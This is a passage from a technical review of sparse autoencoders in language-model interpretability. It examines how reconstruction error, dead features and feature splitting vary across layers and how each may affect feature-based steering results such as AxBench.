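For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues plot error against L0 for layers spaced roughly evenly through both Gemma 2 models. They describe performance as consistent, varying smoothly from layer to layer. A sudden breakdown of the SAEs is therefore unlikely to explain differences in steering between, say, layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model, though a gradual trend in error still could.

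Llama Scope is better suited to comparison within a single model because its SAEs all have an L0 of about 50. Wider dictionaries reconstructed better and had a lower splicing loss. He, Shu and colleagues also tested their residual-stream SAEs, trained on the base model, on chats with the instruction-tuned version. They saw no significant deterioration except at the last layer, whose output goes straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding. Their explained-variance profile can't be plotted on the same axis as Gemma Scope's FVU, for the reason given above.

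*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports the clearest layer-by-layer numbers, though for Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer that models gene activity in single cells rather than language. Every layer's SAE has 4,608 features, with 32 active at each position, so dictionary size and sparsity can't explain differences between layers. The variance explained peaks at about 85 percent at layers 3 and 4, declines, recovers briefly at layers 10 and 11, and ends at 76.8 percent at the last layer. The unexplained share grows by more than half between the best layer and the last. The paper attributes this to later representations being more distributed, which makes them harder to compress into a dictionary of fixed size.

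In the chess network, by contrast, the replacements for attention blocks explain the least variance in the middle layers. Those figures are for the outputs of single blocks, not the residual stream, and neither network processes language. But the two profiles give no reason to assume that error rises steadily with depth in every transformer.

Gemma Scope 2 uses matched L0 targets, which makes the same kind of controlled profile possible for newer language models. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 and 256,000 features at every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3.

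### What the error consists of

Two layers with the same FVU can have different kinds of error. An SAE may lack the direction for some concept, or it may have the direction but apply it imprecisely. Engels and colleagues tried to distinguish these errors in 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, using passages from a large public text collection. They left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, where reconstruction is easier.

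Their method rests on a simple observation. If the dictionary of a two-dimensional SAE has no feature for the vertical axis, the error on an activation $(x, y)$ is $(0, y)$, which is a linear function of the activation. The mistakes that an SAE makes with features it does have come partly from thresholds that switch features on and off, and no linear function captures those well. So Engels and colleagues fitted the best linear map $B$ from activations to errors and split each error in two:

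$$e = \underbrace{B h}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - B h)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

The linear map explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues interpret the linear part mainly as concepts the dictionary lacks, together with dense structure that no short list of features can express. They attribute the nonlinear part mainly to mistakes the SAE introduces. To check this, they built artificial activations from known features and added noise either to the activations or to the SAE's output. The method largely matched each kind of noise to the right source, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. This supports the interpretation, although real activations may contain structure that the artificial ones lack.

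At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, larger dictionaries reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant at a given L0. At earlier and later layers (5 and 19 in the smaller model, 9 and 31 in the larger), the nonlinear error also shrank somewhat. Gemma Scope has fewer SAEs at those layers, so this difference is uncertain.

Engels and colleagues also measured how well a linear function of the activation predicts the squared length of the error. For SAEs with an L0 of about 50, the prediction is poor in the first few layers and explains between 80 and 95 percent of the variation through most of the network. Its accuracy dips slightly in the middle-to-late layers and drops steeply in the last few. These results don't show how large the error is at each layer, because its length can be easy or hard to predict whether the error is large or small.

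They reason that an error made up of missing concepts should have a predictable length, because each concept present in the activation adds its own roughly fixed amount. The drop at both ends of the network suggests that missing concepts make up less of the error there. The four AxBench layers lie away from both ends, so the kind of error probably doesn't change suddenly between the earlier pair and the later pair.

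Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with their reconstruction, adding back one part of the error at a time. Each part restored the lost performance roughly in proportion to its size.

### From error to poor steering

The argument that error causes poor steering has three premises:

1. SAEs leave a larger error at some layers than at others.
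2. Steering with a feature passes that error on to the rest of the network.
3. The error degrades the text enough to lower the steering score.

If all three premises hold, SAE features should steer worse at layers with more error. The Geneformer profile supports the first premise, and the smooth curves for Gemma 2 are consistent with it. The splicing loss partly supports the third, since replacing an activation with its reconstruction makes a model predict text worse. Whether the second holds depends entirely on the form of the intervention.

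Researchers use three forms of steering. Here $f_i$ is the current activation of the chosen feature, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $h = \hat{h} + e$.

**Addition**, as described earlier, gives

$$h + \alpha d_i.$$

**Clamping with the error restored** sets the feature's activation to a chosen value $c$. The operator encodes $h$, changes $f_i$ to $c$ and decodes. The decoder is linear, so its output shifts from $\hat{h}$ to $\hat{h} + (c - f_i)d_i$. The operator then adds back the original error $e$, which gives

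$$\hat{h} + (c - f_i)\,d_i + e = h + (c - f_i)\,d_i.$$

The reconstruction error cancels exactly, whatever its size. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses this method on layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. The method differs from addition only in that the size of the change varies from token to token, because a feature that is already active needs a smaller change to reach $c$.

**Decoding alone** raises the feature by $\alpha$, decodes, and passes on the result without adding anything back:

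$$\hat{h} + \alpha d_i = h - e + \alpha d_i.$$

This form alone lets the SAE's error affect the rest of the network.

Suppose an SAE with decoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and no bias receives the activation $h = (3, 5)$. The encoder gives feature activations of 2 and 4, so the reconstruction is $(2, 4)$ and the error is $(1, 1)$. The operator wants to add 5 along the first direction.

| Intervention | Setting | New activation | With no push |
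|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | $\alpha = 5$ | (8, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Clamping, error restored | $c = 7$ | (8, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Decoding alone | $\alpha = 5$ | (7, 4) | (2, 4) |

Addition and clamping leave the model unchanged when the steering strength is zero. Decoding alone changes the activation even at zero strength, and the splicing loss is the resulting rise in the model's loss. He, Shu and colleagues measured this rise for the wider of the two residual-stream SAEs at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. It was 0.162 in the base model, an 18 percent increase in perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty), and 0.090, or 9 percent, on chats with the instruction-tuned model. They caution that the SAE does not necessarily fit the tuned model better, since the chat text may be less sensitive to the disturbance.

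Replacing activations with the decoder's output alone carries a further risk that neither FVU nor the splicing loss measures. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text from both training and evaluation, so anyone who replaces the activations at those positions is using the SAE on activations it was not trained on.

### What AxBench and its rerun did

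AxBench steers by addition in its main experiments, so the reconstruction error $e$ never enters the computation and can't directly lower the SAE scores at any of the four layers. Two SAEs with FVUs of 0.5 and 0.05 would steer identically if they had the same decoder direction for the concept.

Reconstruction error also can't explain why DiffMean's lead shrinks at the later layers. The lead shrinks mostly because DiffMean's score falls, and DiffMean doesn't use an SAE.

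It is unclear from Arad and colleagues' paper whether their rerun restores the reconstruction error. Their equation has no error term, so taken literally it describes decoding alone. But they describe the procedure as similar to the one Templeton and colleagues used at Anthropic in 2024, and Jørgensen and Hansen credit that same work for a procedure that restores the error. If Arad and colleagues' code also restores it, their intervention reduces to plain addition, as in AxBench.

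Neither possibility supports the direct argument. If they restored the error, it didn't affect their results. If they left it out, their unfiltered SAE features outscored those in AxBench at both layers despite it. Their way of averaging ratings raises the scores, so the comparison shows only that a procedure that may include the error can produce higher published scores than one that excludes it, not that the error was harmless.

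The direct argument applies more strongly to methods that edit many features at once and decode the result, as the refusal steering in Gemma 2 2B did. Unless such a method adds the reconstruction error back, a layer with a high splicing loss will look like a poor place to steer even if its features are good. Running the same edit with and without the error term would measure how much leaving it out affects steering at each layer.

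### Error as a symptom of a poor dictionary

High reconstruction error could also accompany poor steering without causing it. An SAE that reconstructs badly may lack a feature for the concept the operator wants, or may have learned a direction that represents it badly. Either fault would harm steering by addition.

There is good evidence that some of the error consists of missing concepts. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Features from the linear part were about 5 percentage points more interpretable by an automated test, as expected if concepts the first SAE missed make up more of that part. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on text from a single domain explain about 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope's SAEs at every L0. A dictionary seems to represent subjects more completely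 when it has fewer of them to cover.

But FVU doesn't reliably show whether a particular concept is missing. If a concept appears on one token in 10,000 and accounts for half of the variance on those tokens, leaving it out raises the FVU by about 0.00005. Two layers could therefore have nearly identical FVUs when only one has a feature for the concept, or very different FVUs when both have a good one.

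Missing concepts are also unlikely to explain the AxBench scores, because the benchmark's concepts come from descriptions of features already in the dictionary. If those descriptions are accurate, AxBench leaves out the concepts that an SAE with high reconstruction error is most likely to lack. An operator who starts with their own concept may find that the dictionary has no feature for it.

A feature's decoder direction can be wrong even when the reconstruction error is low. If a concept's true direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the decoder direction is $(1, 0)$, the best reconstruction from that feature alone misses 36 percent of the concept's squared length. Other features can supply the missing part, which removes the error but leaves the direction wrong. This happened in the earlier toy example, where one feature mixed law with formality.

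Reconstruction error can also come from faults that don't affect the decoder. Engels and colleagues kept the decoders of several SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and replaced the encoders with a slower search for better feature activations. This lowered the FVU by 3 to 5 percent, so that share of the error came from the encoder, which steering by addition doesn't use. The search hardly reduced the nonlinear error, which is the part that the SAE seems to introduce. Imprecise decoder directions may cause some of that error, but the experiment didn't isolate their effect.

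The most useful way to check whether reconstruction error affects steering is to compare SAEs at the same layer. Gemma Scope has several SAEs for each layer, and the sparser ones reconstruct less well. If high error meant bad directions, features from the sparser SAEs should steer badly. Jørgensen and Hansen found indications that SAEs with low L0 (the sparser ones) and high L0 can both steer Gemma 2 9B. They restore the error after each edit, so their result reflects the directions and the size of the edit, not the splicing loss. L0 also changes which concepts an SAE learns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of error, but it gives no sign that an SAE must reconstruct well for its features to steer.

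## Dead features across layers

In an SAE with 65,536 features, many may never activate on any input. Researchers call these features dead. A dead feature adds nothing to the reconstruction, so training on squared error does not update it. If it was dead from the start, its decoder direction is still close to its random initial value.

A rare feature may activate on only one token in a million because its concept is that uncommon. It may still be useful for steering, but a test on a finite sample can mistake it for a dead feature. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, count a feature as dead if it stays off for 100,000 held-out examples. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, require it to stay off for 10 million tokens. A feature that activates on one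 token in a million has a 90 percent chance of looking dead in the shorter test and about a 1 in 22,000 chance in the longer one. Simon and colleagues found that the share of features counted as dead stops falling at around 100,000 examples, so few features in their SAEs can be that rare.

A dictionary's live size is its nominal size minus its dead features. If 70 percent of the features in a 32,000-feature dictionary are dead, it can represent at most 9,600 concepts. If the share of dead features changes with depth, an operator has more directions to choose from at some layers than at others, even when the SAEs have the same nominal size.

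### A constant offset in the activations

In some layers, a few dimensions of the activation have large values that hardly change from token to token. Simon and colleagues give the example of one dimension that is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A new SAE has random encoder rows of length one and biases of zero. If a row's weight on the constant dimension is +0.01, that dimension adds 10 to the feature's pre-activation, so the feature is always on. If the weight is −0.01, the dimension subtracts 10. The other dimensions almost never offset this, so the ReLU outputs zero on nearly every input.

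The same split works for any activation $h$ with mean $\mu$:

$$w \cdot h = \underbrace{w \cdot \mu}_{\text{same for every input}} + \underbrace{w \cdot (h - \mu)}_{\text{varies with the input}}.$$

A feature is dead by ReLU if the first term is so negative that the second never outweighs it. How often this happens depends on the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert},$$

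where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. Its square is the ratio of squared mean to variance, so a layer whose squared mean is nine times its variance has a $\gamma$ of 3.

Simon and colleagues derive the share of dead features in three steps:

1. In $d$ dimensions, the dot product of a random unit vector with $\mu$ is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. This describes how the constant term differs between features.
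2. For a typical feature, the varying term is roughly normal across inputs, with standard deviation $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ inputs, its largest value is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is about 4.26.
3. A feature therefore dies if its constant term is below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The $\sqrt{d}$ cancels, which leaves

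$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

A TopK SAE sets a higher bar, because a feature must also rank among the $k$ largest on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is large, the constant terms differ so much between features that nearly the same $k$ features rank highest every time. The bar is then almost fixed, and in a dictionary of $n$ features

$$P(\text{dead in a TopK SAE}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

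With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. The two formulas give these shares at initialisation:

| $\gamma$ | Dead by ReLU | Dead in a TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0% | 3% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Limit for very large $\gamma$ | 50% | 99.2% |

The TopK column includes the features that are dead by ReLU. Its first entry is rough because the formula is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3.

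### How well the offset predicts death

Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. They measured $\gamma$ at each layer and counted the dead features in a newly initialised SAE. The rank correlation was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death in the TopK competition. Only 87 of the layers are from language models, all of them small (GPT-2, two Pythia models and two versions of ModernBERT), so the test is better evidence about transformers in general than about the models in the steering studies.

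The share of dead features can vary greatly between layers of the same network. In ESM3, a protein model with 48 layers, it ranged from over 80 percent in early layers to under 20 percent in later ones, with the same SAE settings throughout. The ReLU formula somewhat overestimates the number of dead features in ESM3's middle layers. Activations there occasionally reach eight standard deviations, far enough to switch on features that would stay dead if activations were normally distributed.

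Training can revive dead features, but at very different speeds. Simon and colleagues tracked this in artificial data with a known $\gamma$. Features that were dead only because TopK did not select them recovered within about 200,000 steps, as the activations of the leading features shrank. Features that were dead because ReLU zeroed them recovered only as the SAE's bias learned to subtract $\mu$. With $\gamma$ at 5 or below, this adjustment was 99 percent complete after about 200,000 steps. With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, it was only 50 to 70 percent complete after two million steps, and 75 to 90 percent of the features were still dead.

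Mean-centring sets the SAE's bias to the centre of the activations before training starts. At initialisation, this cut the share of dead features from 83 percent to almost zero in ESM3, and from 98 percent to under 5 percent in AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. This is good evidence that the offset causes these dead features, because nothing else about the SAE changed.

The choice of centre affects how many features are dead. In one layer of ModernBERT, Simon and colleagues found that 55 percent of features were dead without centring. Subtracting the mean raised this to 89 percent, because a few tokens with enormous activations had pulled the mean away from the other tokens. Subtracting the geometric median, which such tokens hardly affect, left no dead features.

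### Activations that vary in few directions

Centring isn't enough if the activations vary mainly along a few directions. Features aligned with those directions have the largest pre-activations on nearly every input, and the rest never reach the top $k$. In Evo1, a DNA model, four of 4,096 directions hold 99 percent of the variance. Centring lowered the share of features dead at initialisation only from 96 to 73 percent, while rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction lowered it to zero. Centring alone was enough at every layer of all five language models that Simon and colleagues tested.

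Wang and colleagues studied the same problem in larger language models. They measured how evenly activations spread across directions by their effective rank,

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the spread along direction $k$ as a share of the total. Two directions with equal spread have an effective rank of 2. If one has three times the spread of the other, the effective rank is 1.75. In the models they examined, the outputs of attention blocks typically had an effective rank of about 60 percent of the available dimensions, against roughly 90 percent for the residual stream.

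They then trained TopK SAEs on both sites in Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. With 32 active features per token, these shares of the features were dead:

| Site and layer | Effective rank | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 7 | 3,664 | 1.6% | 6.7% | 17.1% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 3,611 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 61.3% |
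| Residual stream, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Attention output, layer 7 | 2,351 | 84.8% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Attention output, layer 15 | 2,506 | 68.7% | 79.9% | 87.2% |
| Attention output, layer 23 | 2,654 | 58.5% | 70.5% | 78.8% |

Effective rank explains the contrast between the two sites well. Wang and colleagues also tested this explanation by initializing the features in the directions along which the activations vary most. At layer 15, in SAEs on attention outputs with 50 active features, this cut the number of dead features from about 16,000 to four, out of 32,768. They do not settle exactly how a low rank leads to dead features.

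Effective rank doesn't explain the differences between layers of the residual stream, where most steering is done. The effective ranks at layers 7, 15 and 23 are within 1.5 percent of each other, yet the shares of dead features in the largest dictionary are 17, 61 and 1 percent respectively. Wang and colleagues subtract the mean before computing the rank, so their measure leaves out any constant offset. Their SAEs also start with zero biases, the condition under which an offset kills features. A larger $\gamma$ at layer 15 could therefore explain the higher share there, but they don't report $\gamma$.

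At layer 15, quadrupling the SAE's nominal size from 16,384 to 65,536 features raises the number of live features only from about 12,000 to 25,300. At layer 23, the largest SAE has 64,700 live features. Comparing steering at these two layers with SAEs of the same nominal size can therefore mean comparing dictionaries whose live feature counts differ by a factor of 2.6.

The share of dead features also depends on how many features are active per token, because a sparser SAE gives each feature fewer chances to activate. At layer 15, with 64 active features per token instead of 32, the dead share falls to between 2 and 19 percent, depending on dictionary size. With 128, it is below half a percent.

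### Scores that grow with the length of the activation

The encoder's dot product depends on length as well as direction:

$$w \cdot h = \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert \cos(w, h).$$

An SAE can give very different scores to two tokens whose activations point in the same direction if one activation is longer. Most recent language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block, so the original length has little effect on what the block computes. Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue in *Size Doesn't Matter* that SAEs therefore use much of their capacity to detect length, which the model mostly discards.

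The problem is worst with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK in which all the tokens in a training batch share one budget of active features. Tokens with long activations take more than their share of the budget. Features that would respond to other tokens rarely get selected and hardly train. Naihin and Stambler replaced the dot product with

$$s = e^{b}\,\lVert h \rVert^{a} \cos(w, h) + b_{\mathrm{enc}},$$

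and let training choose $a$. A value of 1 brings back the dependence on length and 0 removes it. In their main runs, on Qwen3-8B with one exponent shared by all features, it settled at about 0.26 at layer 18.

At layer 27 of the same model, they compared dictionaries with 80 active features per token, trained without any extra loss for reviving dead features:

| SAE | Nominal size | Dead | Live size |
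|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product scoring | about 16,000 | 77.4% | about 3,700 |
| Dot-product scoring | about 49,000 | 89.4% | about 5,200 |
| Cosine scoring | about 16,000 | 28.2% | about 11,800 |

Tripling the dictionary size added only about 1,500 live features, while changing the score added about 8,000. These SAEs start with their bias at the geometric median of the activations, so a constant offset probably doesn't explain the difference.

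The length of a token's activation isn't the whole cause, though. An ordinary TopK SAE selects features separately for each token, and a long activation multiplies all the scores on that token equally, so their order doesn't change. Yet 91.7 percent of the features in such an SAE at layer 18 were still dead. Naihin and Stambler attribute this to the other length in the formula, the length of the encoder row, because a feature with a long row can outrank the others on most tokens. Fixing the rows at length one reduced the dead share only to 80.5 percent, but in a variant that ranks features by absolute value, the same change reduced it from 92.4 percent to zero.

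### Why the reports disagree

These numbers are hard to reconcile with two other reports on language models. He, Shu and colleagues trained the Llama Scope SAEs without a loss term for reviving dead features, because such features were "rarely an issue". Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead features on every language model for which they completed training.

Part of the disagreement with Llama Scope comes from which activations the SAEs were trained on. Wang and colleagues counted the dead features in the published Llama Scope SAEs and found many in the attention-output SAEs at every layer and in the MLP-output SAEs at the last two layers, but few in the residual-stream SAEs. The remark by He, Shu and colleagues therefore holds for the residual stream, which matters most for steering, but not for the whole suite.

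In the residual stream at layer 15, 46 percent of the features in Wang and colleagues' own SAEs were dead with 32 active features per token, and 8 percent with 64. Llama Scope's SAEs have the same nominal size and about 50 active features per token. One likely reason their share of dead features differs is the training schedule, which starts with 4,096 active features per token and lowers the number to the target over the first tenth of training. He, Shu and colleagues introduced this schedule after finding that, with a fixed number, some features did not activate until halfway through training. Their learning rate was also 20 times as high as Wang and colleagues'.

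Simon and colleagues worked under easier conditions. They trained one SAE per model, at a middle layer of a small network, with only 8,192 features and 64 active. They tried several learning rates and kept the run with the lowest error. In Wang and colleagues' most similar SAEs, with 16,384 features and 64 active, less than 2 percent of features were dead at all three residual-stream layers, so the two studies broadly agree.

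The high figures for Qwen3-8B come from a stress test. Most published recipes include an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With that loss, Naihin and Stambler's BatchTopK SAEs had almost no dead features. It doesn't always prevent dead features, since the TopK SAE with 91.7 percent dead also used it. Simon and colleagues found that the loss helps at moderate $\gamma$ but does little when $\gamma$ is very high.

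The dead share thus depends on the training recipe as much as on the layer. But among recipes that leave many features dead, the share varies with depth in a similar way. In Llama 3.1 8B with 32 active features, the middle of the three layers tested had the highest dead share. Without the auxiliary loss, the same was true in Qwen3-8B (61 percent dead at layer 9, 83 at layer 18 and 78 at layer 27) and in Gemma 2 2B (54 percent at layer 7, 69 at layer 13 and 60 at layer 19). These results suggest a peak in the middle of the network, but they cover only three layers per model. The pattern doesn't hold for all transformers, since ESM3 has the highest dead share in its early layers.

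### From dead features to steering

People don't steer with dead features because these features never activate. They have no example texts to base a description on, and a search for features that respond to a concept can't find them. Dead features can affect steering only by leaving the autoencoder with no live feature for a concept, or with coarser live features than it would otherwise have.

Simon and colleagues found direct evidence of lost coverage, though not in a language model. At layer 24 of ESM3, they checked how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one feature that detected them well. An ordinary SAE with 8,192 features covered 73 concepts, while a mean-centred SAE with 2,048 features covered 100. An operator looking for a particular concept would therefore be more likely to find it in the smaller SAE.

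AxBench takes its concepts from live features, so concepts lost to dead features can't lower its scores. But the scores could fall if the remaining features are coarser. Suppose one of the two features in the earlier law-and-formality example dies. With equal numbers of informal legal texts at (4, 0), formal letters at (0, 4) and formal legal texts at (4, 4), the best direction for the surviving feature is (0.71, 0.71), so steering with it would add as much formality as law.

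Naihin and Stambler's results give little sign of such coarsening. In one comparison without the auxiliary loss, the dot-product SAE had 3,529 live features and a version that scores by cosine alone had 16,332. A language model rated 82 percent of the dot-product SAE's live features as interpretable, compared with 80 percent of the cosine version's, so the features that survived heavy death were about as easy to interpret.

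A high share of dead features didn't make individual features worse detectors of labelled concepts either. In the TopK SAE with 91.7 percent dead features, the best single feature for each concept classified texts with an average accuracy of 73 percent. BatchTopK SAEs of the same nominal size, trained with the loss that keeps nearly all features alive, scored 53, 69 and 73 percent in different runs. This evidence is indirect, because a feature can be easy to interpret and a good detector but still steer badly.

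None of these studies measures how dead features affect steering at different layers. The closest is a small test by Naihin and Stambler, who amplified 11 features from a dot-product SAE and 9 from a cosine-scored one. The two sets of features changed the model's predictions by nearly the same amount. However, both SAEs had almost no dead features, and the test measured only the size of the change, not whether the text moved towards the feature's concept.

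Dead features can't explain DiffMean's decline at the later AxBench layers. They might still affect the SAE scores there, but AxBench uses JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, and the proportions of dead features reported for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B may not apply to them. To measure the effect, researchers could train two SAEs at the same layer with the same nominal size and L0, one with many dead features and one with few, and use both to steer toward concepts chosen in advance. Repeating this at several layers would show whether dead features contribute to the differences between layers.

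## Dictionary size and feature splitting across layers

A dictionary with many live features can still lack the one an operator wants. A small SAE might have a single feature for legal text, while a larger one trained on the same activations may have separate features for contracts, crime, patents and divorce, but none for law in general. In this process, called feature splitting, several narrow features replace a general one as the dictionary grows. If SAEs split concepts more at some layers than at others, steering with single features should work worse at the layers with more splitting.

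### Splitting, absorption and new features

Absorption is a related fault in which the general feature survives but fails to activate on some relevant texts. A law feature might activate on contracts, crime and divorce but not on patent texts, because a patent feature activates there and its decoder direction already includes the legal content. Absorption mainly harms detection. A description based on the law feature's activations will leave out patents, and a search using labelled examples will score the feature too low. The law feature's decoder direction may still be good, so adding it can steer towards law. Switching the feature off works less well, because the patent feature still supplies legal content in patent texts.

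A larger dictionary may also represent concepts that the smaller one missed. He, Shu and colleagues found a possible case at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE with about 131,000 features has one that activates only on Brexit, while the closest feature in the SAE a quarter of that size covers historical movements in general. They count the Brexit feature as entirely new, but it could also be the result of splitting the general feature. The difference between a new feature and a split one is partly a matter of degree, because a split feature always carries some detail that the general feature lacked.

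### Why training favours narrow features

Suppose that legal texts come in four equally common kinds. Let $p$ be the direction they all share and $q_1, \dots, q_4$ the directions specific to each kind, all of length one and at right angles to each other. A text of kind $i$ has the activation

$$h_i = 0.6\,p + 0.8\,q_i,$$

which also has length one. Three dictionaries could represent these texts:

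| Dictionary | Features | Active per text | Squared error | Loss with an L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general feature | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | $0.48 + \lambda$ |
| Separate features for $p$ and each $q_i$ | 5 | 2 | 0 | $2\lambda$ |
| Four narrow features, one along each $h_i$ | 4 | 1 | 0 | $\lambda$ |

The five-feature dictionary would suit an operator best, because one of its decoder directions is $p$. But the four narrow features reconstruct the texts just as well with half as many active features, so their loss is lower for any positive $\lambda$. An L1 penalty gives the same ranking, since the feature activations on each text add up to 1.4 with separate features and 1 with narrow ones. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but a narrow feature takes up only one of its $k$ places, which leaves more places for reconstructing the rest of the activation.

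Dictionary size matters because each narrow feature takes up a dictionary entry. If an SAE has only one feature available for law, a general law feature gives the lowest error, 0.48. With three more features, the SAE can remove that error without increasing the number of features active at once.

Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that the sparsity penalty works this way in practice, and that wide SAEs therefore use some of their capacity for frequent combinations of features they already have. They leave open whether this makes the SAEs more or less useful. Giving a combination its own feature reduces the penalty more when the combination is common, so training should tend to split common concepts before rare ones.

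### What splitting does to a steering vector

Each narrow feature in the example has a cosine of 0.6 with $p$. The average of all four is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} h_i = 0.6\,p + 0.2\,(q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4).$$

Its length is $\sqrt{0.36 + 4 \times 0.04} \approx 0.72$, so its cosine with $p$ is $0.6/0.72 \approx 0.83$. Averaging keeps the shared part at full size and shrinks the parts that differ.

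At a steering strength of 10, the patent feature adds 6 units along the shared legal direction and 8 along the patent direction. The average direction adds 8.3 units along the shared legal direction and 2.8 along each of the four specific legal directions. Raising the patent feature's strength to 13.9 also adds 8.3 units along the shared legal direction, but it adds 11.1 along the patent direction, so an answer that should only have sounded legal may end up being about patents.

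DiffMean averages in the same way when its examples are varied. With $n$ equally common kinds of text, the cosine is

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64/n}},$$

which is 0.95 for 16 kinds and approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The general feature of the smallest dictionary points along the average too, because that is the single direction that best reconstructs the four activations. In this example, the smaller dictionary therefore steers towards law better than the larger one, although it reconstructs much worse.

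Splitting doesn't matter to an operator who wants to steer toward patents specifically. It also matters less in AxBench, which takes its concepts from feature descriptions, so a narrow feature usually comes with a narrow concept and equally narrow examples for DiffMean. Splitting lowers the SAE score there only when the description is broader than the feature, for instance when the patent feature is labeled "legal terms". It is more likely to be a problem for someone who starts with their own concept rather than a feature description.

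The side effects also depend on the later layers. If those layers process all legal texts the same way, the surplus along the patent direction has little effect, and a narrow feature at a higher strength works as well as the average.

### Combining neighbouring features

If splitting spreads a concept across several features, adding those features together should improve steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested this in methods that already steer with a hundred or more features at once. These methods score each feature by how differently it activates on examples with and without the desired behaviour, and keep the $k$ highest-scoring features. The steering vector is the sum of these features' decoder directions, each weighted by the feature's mean activation, with a minus sign for features of the unwanted behaviour.

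A feature's score only imperfectly predicted how well it steered. In Gemma 2 2B, Liu and colleagues built 32 sets of features, each combining the top 50 with another 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100. The researchers also compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same activations. Most low-ranked features pointed well away from the probe's direction, but a few were close to it. Feature splitting could explain these exceptions, because one fragment of a concept may activate often in the examples while another, equally good for steering, rarely does.

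Their method works down the ranking, selecting each top feature along with its neighbours, the features in the top $2k$ with the most similar decoder directions, until it has $k$ features in total. It then reduces each neighbour's weight in proportion to its similarity to the top features. As a result, neighbours of the highest-ranked features replace some of the original top $k$.

Liu and colleagues tested the change with four scoring rules on three tasks: answering from a supplied passage that contradicts what the model has memorised, making movie reviews more positive, and avoiding toxic text. They steered at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 and 131,000 features. The success rate rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and rule, by an average of about 1 percentage point in Gemma and 1.8 in Llama. The largest gain, from 80.8 to 85.3 percent, was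 on toxicity in Llama. In the larger Gemma 3 12B, 11 of 12 combinations improved, by about 1 point on average.

These gains are consistent but small, and splitting may not explain all of them. Some of the neighbours the method found in Gemma 2 2B have little to do with each other. For example, a feature for medical test results has a cosine similarity of 0.44 with one for punctuation marks. Features for anger and profanity, which look like fragments of one concept, have a cosine similarity of only 0.20. Similarity still seems to matter, since random features from the same pool worked less well than neighbours. However, the baseline scores in that control don't match those in the main experiment.

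Using many features made a bigger difference than choosing neighbours. Liu and colleagues also steered with an ordinary difference of means at the same layer. In five of the six pairings of model and task, all four SAE rules beat it even without neighbours. The exception was the passage task in Gemma 2 2B, where the averaged vector succeeded 60.3 percent of the time and the best SAE version 60.1 percent. The comparison somewhat favoured the SAE methods, because the researchers set $k$ for each one from its own results in an earlier sweep. Still, the result agrees with the refusal experiment in the same model, where a combination of many features also did better than an averaged vector.

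### Similarity within a dictionary

Neighbour selection at layer 14 can't show whether splitting is worse at other depths, so we need a measure that works at any layer. In the law example, any two narrow features have a cosine of 0.36, even though $p$ and the $q_i$ are all at right angles. Researchers therefore average the cosine between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, and use this as a rough sign of splitting.

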